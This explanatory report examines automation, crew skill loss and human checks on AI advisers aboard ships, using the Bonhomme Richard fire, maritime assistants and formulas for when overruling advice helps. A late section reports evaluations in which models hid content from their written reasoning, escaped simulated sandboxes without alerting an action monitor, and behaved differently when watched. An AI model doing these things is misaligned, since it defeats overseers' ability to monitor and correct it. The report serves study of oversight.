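It is also uncertain how much foam would have reached the flames, because two sailors saw a glow near the starboard side and the button sent foam to the port side. The investigators still judged that even the degraded system would have limited the fire's intensity and slowed its spread.

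Many of the crew did not know about the button, but at least one sailor thought of using the foam in time. He said that he asked to start the sprinklers and that the duty fire marshal told him they were unavailable or would not be used. The fire marshal and the duty officer did not remember the conversation.

The duty officer ordered the power cut because he wrongly believed that an electrical fault had caused the fire. The investigators could not establish whether his order led someone to open the breakers. Opening them disabled both the foam and the ship's hoses, because the ship had no backup power. With an automatic foam system, nobody would have had to find the button, but the system would still have depended on the same maintenance and pumps.

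### How crews can keep the skill

The US Navy's record of saving ships damaged in combat suggests that training matters. *Case Studies in Damage Control* (Middaugh and Pitrof, 2025) includes the frigate Samuel B. Roberts, whose well-trained crew kept it afloat after it hit a mine in 1988. According to the book's foreword, combat has tested the Navy's damage control only a handful of times in 75 years, without the loss of a warship. Most sailors never experience such an event, so nearly all their practice has to come from drills.

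In a drill without the aid, the crew switches off the software and diagnoses a fault or plots a fire by hand. This shows whether the crew can still do the work, but drilling alone doesn't restore skill, as the crew of Bonhomme Richard showed by failing 14 drills. Someone has to find out why the crew was slow, fix the cause and run the drill again.

The crew should also practise with equipment missing. A useful exercise on Bonhomme Richard would have been to send a sailor to the vehicle area, declare the nearest two hoses unusable and ask for another way to attack the fire. It would have taken a few minutes and might have led someone to the foam button.

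**Drills with a failed or misleading aid.** Seeing an aid fail once made students in the laboratory less likely to follow its later mistakes, but nobody has shown how long this effect would last at sea. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Instructors can avoid much of this risk by planting errors only in drills and revealing them afterwards.

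**Manual running.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Suppose the six engineers on the invented ship each connect a generator by hand once a month, and each session takes 20 minutes:

6 × 12 = 72 connections a year

72 × 20 minutes = 24 hours a year

Extra starts would add about 10% to the usual 730 and wear the engines slightly faster. Engineers can avoid this extra wear by taking over starts that the ship needs anyway. They should do this in open water, with a second engineer watching and a relay that blocks a badly timed connection, because connecting a generator out of step can damage it.

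Each engineer would then have 12 attempts a year instead of the original 122. Bainbridge gives no figure for how quickly these skills fade, so the owner should time the engineers after gaps of one, three and six months without practice and use the results to set the practice interval.

Simulators can reproduce failures that would be too dangerous to create aboard a ship. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but trainees need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Instructors can't simulate a fault that no one has thought of, but they can surprise trainees with rare faults and teach general ways of investigating faults. A standard simulator also can't teach sailors where the controls are on their own ship or which hoses are currently missing.

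The Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet, used to send a team of about ten people to assess each ship's maintenance every three years. It now assigns each of its representatives three or four ships, and they go aboard at least once a month to work with the sailors. This should help people ashore get to know each ship, but the force gives no figures for how it affects sailors' skill. Shore experts who expect to help in an emergency also need to practise with the crew. The firefighters at San Diego had not done this effectively.

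If a short-handed ship adds drills without removing other work, its crew may gain practice but lose alertness. GAO reports that most US service members have said in surveys for over a decade that they sleep six hours or less a night. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. An owner calculating the wages saved by automation should therefore subtract the cost of training hours.

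### When taking over is dangerous or impossible

There is still a strong case for relying on automation. Fighting a fire by hand puts people in smoke, and a sailor on Bonhomme Richard fainted while making sure that others had left their sleeping quarters. The explosion would probably have killed or badly injured anyone still in the upper vehicle area, where a sprinkler can operate without risking anyone. Crews shouldn't enter a burning compartment just to keep their skills sharp, because they can practise in training smoke and leave the real fire to the sprinklers when those work.

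Manual control was never a realistic backup for some failures. Bainbridge argued that if a plant can fail dangerously within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response whatever the cost, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. A few sailors on a complex warship may be unable to replace software that coordinates hundreds of valves, however often they drill, and an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to take over.

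*Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* points out that people remain part of any automated system, so none can be free of failures. An uncrewed ship still depends on the people who design its software and maintain its pumps, and a mistake made in port may not show until the ship is far from help.

Such a ship needs a second automatic system with its own sensors and power, or a safe condition it can enter by itself. In a channel, where stopping is dangerous, the ship might need to keep steering or have tugs nearby. A remote operator can help choose what to do but can't make physical repairs, such as replacing a burst pipe.

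Before a navy cuts a ship's crew, it could run the ship with the smaller crew for several weeks and disable one automatic function at a time without warning. Observers would record which jobs the crew finished before the damage became serious, including at night and with some sailors declared injured. If the crew repeatedly failed to take over a function in time, the navy would have to keep more people aboard, simplify the equipment or install a second automatic system.

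## What carries over to more capable AI advisers

Navies and shipping companies have begun introducing language-model assistants for their staff, partly because experienced engineers are scarce. Most of these assistants answer questions from manuals and cannot operate machinery. Research on how people check advice has mainly studied alarms, expert systems and laboratory aids with scripted errors, so some findings may not apply to these assistants.

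### Assistants already in use

*AI chatbot launch supports safer, smarter workdays* (2025), from the Norwegian tanker company Odfjell, describes the first version of its chatbot, which searched operating procedures, staff policies and IT support pages. More than 300 people a month now use the chatbot for over 3,000 interactions, according to *How Odfjell turned AI into a tool crews actually use*. Each answer links to its source. The usage figures combine seafarers with office staff, so they don't show how much anyone uses the chatbot aboard ship. They also don't measure whether its answers are correct.

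The Dutch navy's EngineTalk comes closer to engineering advice. In *EngineTalk*, Maas, Smit and Linden describe an assistant for the diesel engines of one class of four ships. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the manual passages closest to the engineer's question and gives them to the language model with the question. The engineer enters the symptoms, and EngineTalk suggests ways to find the fault. It then proposes a list of repair steps for the engineer to accept, and drafts the maintenance record afterwards. The model runs on computers ashore, so a ship can't use the assistant without a connection. The team plans to install it aboard.

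The team chose measures for testing EngineTalk, including how often its answers match the retrieved passages and how often they are factually correct. Gathering the data proved too difficult, so the team relied on feedback sessions with crews, who were enthusiastic and said they found information much faster. The model was weak on numbers such as valve pressures and oil temperatures, which engineers particularly need to get right. It also sometimes made things up, though the team judged that this happened too rarely to make the model useless. Because of the risk of automation bias, the team urges engineers to read the linked source as well as the answer.

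Everllence, the engine maker formerly called MAN Energy Solutions, makes a stronger claim for its CEON TechBot. Gathmann, a journalist writing for the company, reports that the company has quietly released the assistant to customers. One of its managers says restricting the model to the documents for a customer's own engine ensures it will not hallucinate, and that it will answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. The company gives no test results. EngineTalk, which also draws its answers from selected documents, still made things up.

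The US Navy has a shore-based assistant called LOOKOUT AI that ranks ships' maintenance jobs by urgency. *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026) quotes an officer who says it already works better than the standard sorting process, although it "isn't fully developed yet". There are no published error rates. An urgent job ranked near the bottom of the list could easily go unnoticed.

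Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* that the Pentagon also put a version of ChatGPT on its GenAI.mil platform in August 2026. It is available for work with controlled unclassified information. But Navy lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi write in *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance* that GenAI.mil has limited use aboard a warship, which may have little bandwidth or have to stop transmitting to avoid detection.

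### Plans and product announcements

Lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi propose running a smaller model on an onboard computer to help sailors troubleshoot a nuclear propulsion plant. The model would only advise, and sailors would check each recommendation against the manual it cites. Greenbaum and Freschi expect retrieval to remove the danger of hallucinations, but experience with EngineTalk doesn't support that much confidence.

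NAVWAR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Electronic Performance Support System (EPSS)* asked companies to offer an assistant for the people who run and maintain the US Navy's tactical networks. Proposals were due in September 2026. The assistant must cite a source for every answer, fall back on keyword search if the AI fails, and keep logs that reveal tampering. Features to stop users losing their skills are "desired" but not required. One company asked what the assistant should display when it has no well-supported answer, and the Navy declined to say. The Navy should settle this before buying anything, because an assistant that always produces an answer will sometimes guess.

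A vendor's confidence can also change quickly. In Cruise & Ferry's *Alfred Maritime launches AI-powered platform for energy efficiency advice*, Alfred Maritime's managing director says the company showed AI features to some customers in 2025 while it was "still unsure about the model's answers". He says it now fully believes in the product.

### What a link to the manual can prove

A link lets the engineer check whether the assistant has reported its source accurately, but an accurate report doesn't show that the source applies to the ship. EngineTalk's manuals cover several propulsion arrangements, so the model could accurately quote a passage about the wrong arrangement. The team found that telling the model which arrangement the ship uses helped a great deal.

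Someone has to keep that information up to date. On Dali, the manuals would have described fuel pumps that restart automatically, but the crew was using a flushing pump that did not. An assistant that relied on the manuals would have cited them correctly and still given advice for a different fuel system. On Viking Sky, nobody aboard had a reliable minimum level for the oil tanks, so an assistant searching the ship's documents might not have found one.

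### When overruling the adviser helps

Whether a human check improves decisions depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of advice that is right, c the share of wrong advice that people catch and correct, and r the share of right advice that they wrongly replace. The check changes the share of correct decisions by

(1 − q)c − qr

Suppose engineers correct 40% of wrong advice and wrongly replace 5% of right advice. The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations.

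| Share of advice that is right | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice wrongly replaced | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | +40 |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −5 |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | −41 |

The same engineers raise the accuracy of a mediocre adviser by 4 percentage points and lower that of an excellent one by about 4. They are no worse at checking in the last row, but the excellent adviser leaves them far fewer errors to catch and far more good recommendations to overrule by mistake.

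The check improves accuracy only if

c ÷ r > q ÷ (1 − q)

These engineers catch 40% of errors and wrongly replace 5% of good recommendations, a ratio of 8. They need a ratio above 4 when the advice is right 80% of the time, and above 49 when it is right 98% of the time. To reach 49 while still catching 40% of errors, they could wrongly replace only about one good recommendation in 120.

Even a good independent test may not be accurate enough to check a more capable adviser. The test of flagged machines in the invented fleet rejected 95% of false alerts and 10% of true ones, a ratio of 9.5. It was very useful when only 15% of alerts were right, but if an adviser were right 98% of the time, rejecting its advice whenever the test contradicted it would make decisions less accurate. If the engineers rejected advice only after two independent tests had contradicted it, they would reject about 1%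 of good advice and still catch about 90% of errors, so checking would improve accuracy again.

In practice, c and r will change as the adviser improves. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers c, but engineers may also overrule it less often, which lowers r. A company therefore has to measure both, not just count how often engineers overrule the adviser. In the last row of the table, they overrule it 57 times and are right only 8 of those times.

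### When one error outweighs the rest

Accuracy counts a needless filter change and the loss of a ship as one error each. To weight them by harm, let W be the average harm avoided by correcting wrong advice and R the average harm caused by replacing right advice. The check is then worthwhile if

(1 − q)cW > qrR

With advice that is right 98% of the time, W must be more than about six times R.

Suppose 19 of the 20 wrong recommendations would waste 10 hours of work each, but the other would disable the ship in a channel, a loss equivalent to 20,000 hours. Each good recommendation that the engineers replace also costs 10 hours. On average,

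saved by the check: 0.40 × (19 × 10 + 20,000) = 8,076 hours

lost through the check: 49 × 10 = 490 hours

The check makes the average decision less accurate but still saves about 7,600 hours. It would be worthwhile even if the engineers caught the disastrous recommendation only one time in 40.

But refusing good advice can also be disastrous. If just one of the 49 wrongly replaced recommendations would have prevented an equally bad blackout, the check would lose more than 20,000 hours and save about 8,000. The argument from catastrophe supports a human check only when refusing is safer than accepting. It is usually safer to wait until everyone is out of the engine room before releasing carbon dioxide, but it usually isn't safer to refuse to start a standby generator.

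Engineers would wrongly replace fewer good recommendations if they checked only those that could do serious harm. If there are 50 of these, including the disastrous one, they would wrongly replace two or three good recommendations, instead of 49 if they checked everything, and would still have a 40% chance of preventing the disaster. The master and chief engineer should decide which actions belong in this group, because the model may fail to flag its own mistake as dangerous.

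### Experiments with people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together usually improved on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better. The overruling formula predicts this pattern.

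Minerva-DCA outscored Navy officers in simulated emergencies in the 1990s, so damage control has already had an adviser that could outperform its supervisors. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which did not involve language-model assistants. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better when people and AI created something together, such as a piece of text. Engineers and AI may therefore work better together on writing maintenance records than on diagnoses that the engineer has to approve.

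The best experiments with language models come from medicine, where people also diagnose faults from incomplete evidence. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. However, the researchers gave GPT-4 carefully written instructions and a complete description of each case, so it never had to examine a patient.

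Ordinary users may not describe a problem well enough to get good advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people without them. Users often left out important details. An engineer who types that a generator is hot, but does not mention that someone cleaned its cooler yesterday, could get similarly poor advice from an excellent model. Test scores based on complete written descriptions of faults will therefore overstate how much a ship's assistant helps.

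Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) came closer to a test of oversight in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, advice from a language model on six cases. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. These doctors averaged about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received the unaltered advice. Because everyone received advice, the experiment does not show how the doctors would have done without it. Still, it suggests that expertise and some training do not fully protect doctors from a model's mistakes.

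All of these models are now old. A newer one will probably be right more often, but this does not make an engineer better at recognising when it is wrong.

### Where experience with older automation still applies

Engineers have no more attention to spare for a language model than for any other adviser, and its advice may take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds. In the fuel fire described earlier, the engineer had 30 seconds to understand the advice and 30 to check it:

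200 ÷ 240 × 60 = 50 seconds

60 − 50 = 10 seconds left

A short recommendation from a list the crew already knows would suit this emergency much better than a conversation.

Shared sensors also remain a problem. A capable model might identify a faulty oil temperature sensor that a fixed alarm limit would miss, by comparing its high reading with normal readings from the rest of the engine. But if only one sensor measures a quantity and no other reading depends on that quantity, even a better model has nothing to compare the reading with.

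Rare failures are equally hard to measure in any adviser. If a model gives no dangerous answers in a set of representative tests, its owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ number of tests

Showing that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous takes about 3,000 tests without a dangerous answer. Odfjell's chatbot handles that many interactions in a month, so routine questions could provide enough tests if an expert checked every answer, but no fleet has 3,000 real fires to learn from.

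### Where the comparison weakens

A wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiments was a single statement that the operator could check with a few readings. A language model may produce a repair plan with 12 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is

0.99¹² = 89%

About one plan in nine would contain an error, perhaps one wrong step among 11 sensible ones. The plan might also leave out a necessary step, such as closing a second valve. The engineer can't find the omission by clicking the links, because a missing step has no link.

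Language models can also be persuasive in ways that an alarm cannot. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people were more confident in longer explanations even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. An engineer who doubts a recommendation may ask the model to justify it and receive a convincing argument instead of new evidence. The aids in the older experiments only displayed a message, so those experiments offer little guidance on how people respond when an adviser answers their objections.

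The errors may be unfamiliar too. Engineers know that a temperature sensor can drift, stick or lose its connection. They have less experience with a repair procedure that is correct except for a nonexistent part number or an oil pressure meant for a different version of the engine. In the laboratory, practice with one kind of automation failure did not protect people from another. Drills should therefore use mistakes that the ship's own model has made, and instructors will need new examples when the model changes.

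Finally, the adviser may know more than the person reviewing its advice. Maas and colleagues consider it a benefit that EngineTalk reduces the expertise needed to begin maintenance work. This raises the same problem as the forecasting software meant for junior technicians, because the least experienced people end up checking the advice.

An engineer who cannot judge a model's reasoning can sometimes still judge its recommendation by the result. If the model recommends switching to a spare filter, the engineer can do so and see whether the pressure recovers. This works when the result appears quickly and the crew can reverse the action. It does not work for a plan to flood an empty compartment to level a damaged ship, because the crew may not discover that the plan was wrong until the ship is capsizing.

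### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or a second program can read this reasoning and may find, for example, that the model has confused two versions of an engine. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone.

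This check may be getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

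The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computer environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a version from before the model's release, with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of the tests. The share of all tests that ended in an undetected escape was therefore about

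0.36 × 0.45 = 16%

None of this evidence comes from ships. An assistant that misreads a manual is not trying to hide its mistake, so its written reasoning may still reveal it. The mathematics result matters more for engineers, because it suggests that a capable model could reach a diagnosis without writing down the step where it went wrong. A small model running aboard may have to write out more of its reasoning, but this advantage could disappear as small models improve.

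The institute still considers monitoring useful, but an engineer with a spare minute would usually do better to measure a pressure or temperature directly than to read the model's explanation.

### The case for human approval

Human approval is most valuable in situations the designers did not foresee, where a person may have knowledge the software lacks. Greenbaum and Freschi also argue that nuclear propulsion is too dangerous for sailors to leave critical thinking to software. They compare their proposal to teaching naval officers to use paper charts even though ships have reliable electronic ones.

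An engineer's approval is a real check only if the engineer has independent evidence, enough time to use it and the skill to recognise a bad recommendation. Refusing the recommendation must also leave the ship in an acceptable condition.

The owner can test these conditions with an experiment like the one proposed earlier for damage control aids, using past faults whose causes are known. A model that is 98% accurate would make only about 100 errors in 5,000 recommendations, so the owner will have to plant most of the wrong advice. The results would give the owner values for c and r.

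### The case for limits and tests set in advance

The alternative is to decide before the voyage what the software may do, as in the list of automatic actions described earlier, and to test it within those limits. This avoids much of the harm from overruling good advice, because nobody has to approve each routine action.

Limits on a more capable adviser need to work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. EngineTalk has instructions to stay on the subject of engine maintenance, which is reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions. If a model could operate valves, a separate control system should block any command outside an approved list.

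An AI model that cannot send commands to a valve can still persuade an engineer to open it when it should stay shut. Crew members therefore need rules for using the model's advice, such as taking every pressure, temperature and part number from the manual rather than from the model, and following the ship's written procedure whenever they isolate a machine for repair.

Testing in advance works only if the tests resemble the conditions at sea and the software stays the same afterwards. Greenbaum and Freschi, however, propose updating their model's library every month. Even changing its documents can alter the advice, so the owner should repeat the most important tests after each update.

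In AISI's tests, models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. A good result in port might therefore be weaker evidence than it seems of how a model will behave at sea. One way to reduce this problem is to run the assistant during ordinary voyages for several months and record its advice without showing it to the crew. Experts could later compare the advice with what the engineers found when they opened the machines. Because the crew would not act on the advice, the trial would also avoid the misleading feedback described earlier.

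Limits and tests are probably better protection than human approval for urgent actions on the crew's automatic list, such as starting a standby generator. Human approval is better suited to a long repair plan for a machine that is already stopped, because the engineer has time to take measurements and can work through the plan one step at a time.

The hardest case is an untested emergency, such as fire and flooding together after a collision, in which the AI adviser has more expertise than the crew and the crew can't check the sensors. Human approval adds little protection there, and limits written for simpler emergencies may block the action that would save the ship. The captain could use the model for narrower questions with answers that people can verify, such as which doors are still open, but would need experienced officers aboard to make the overall plan.
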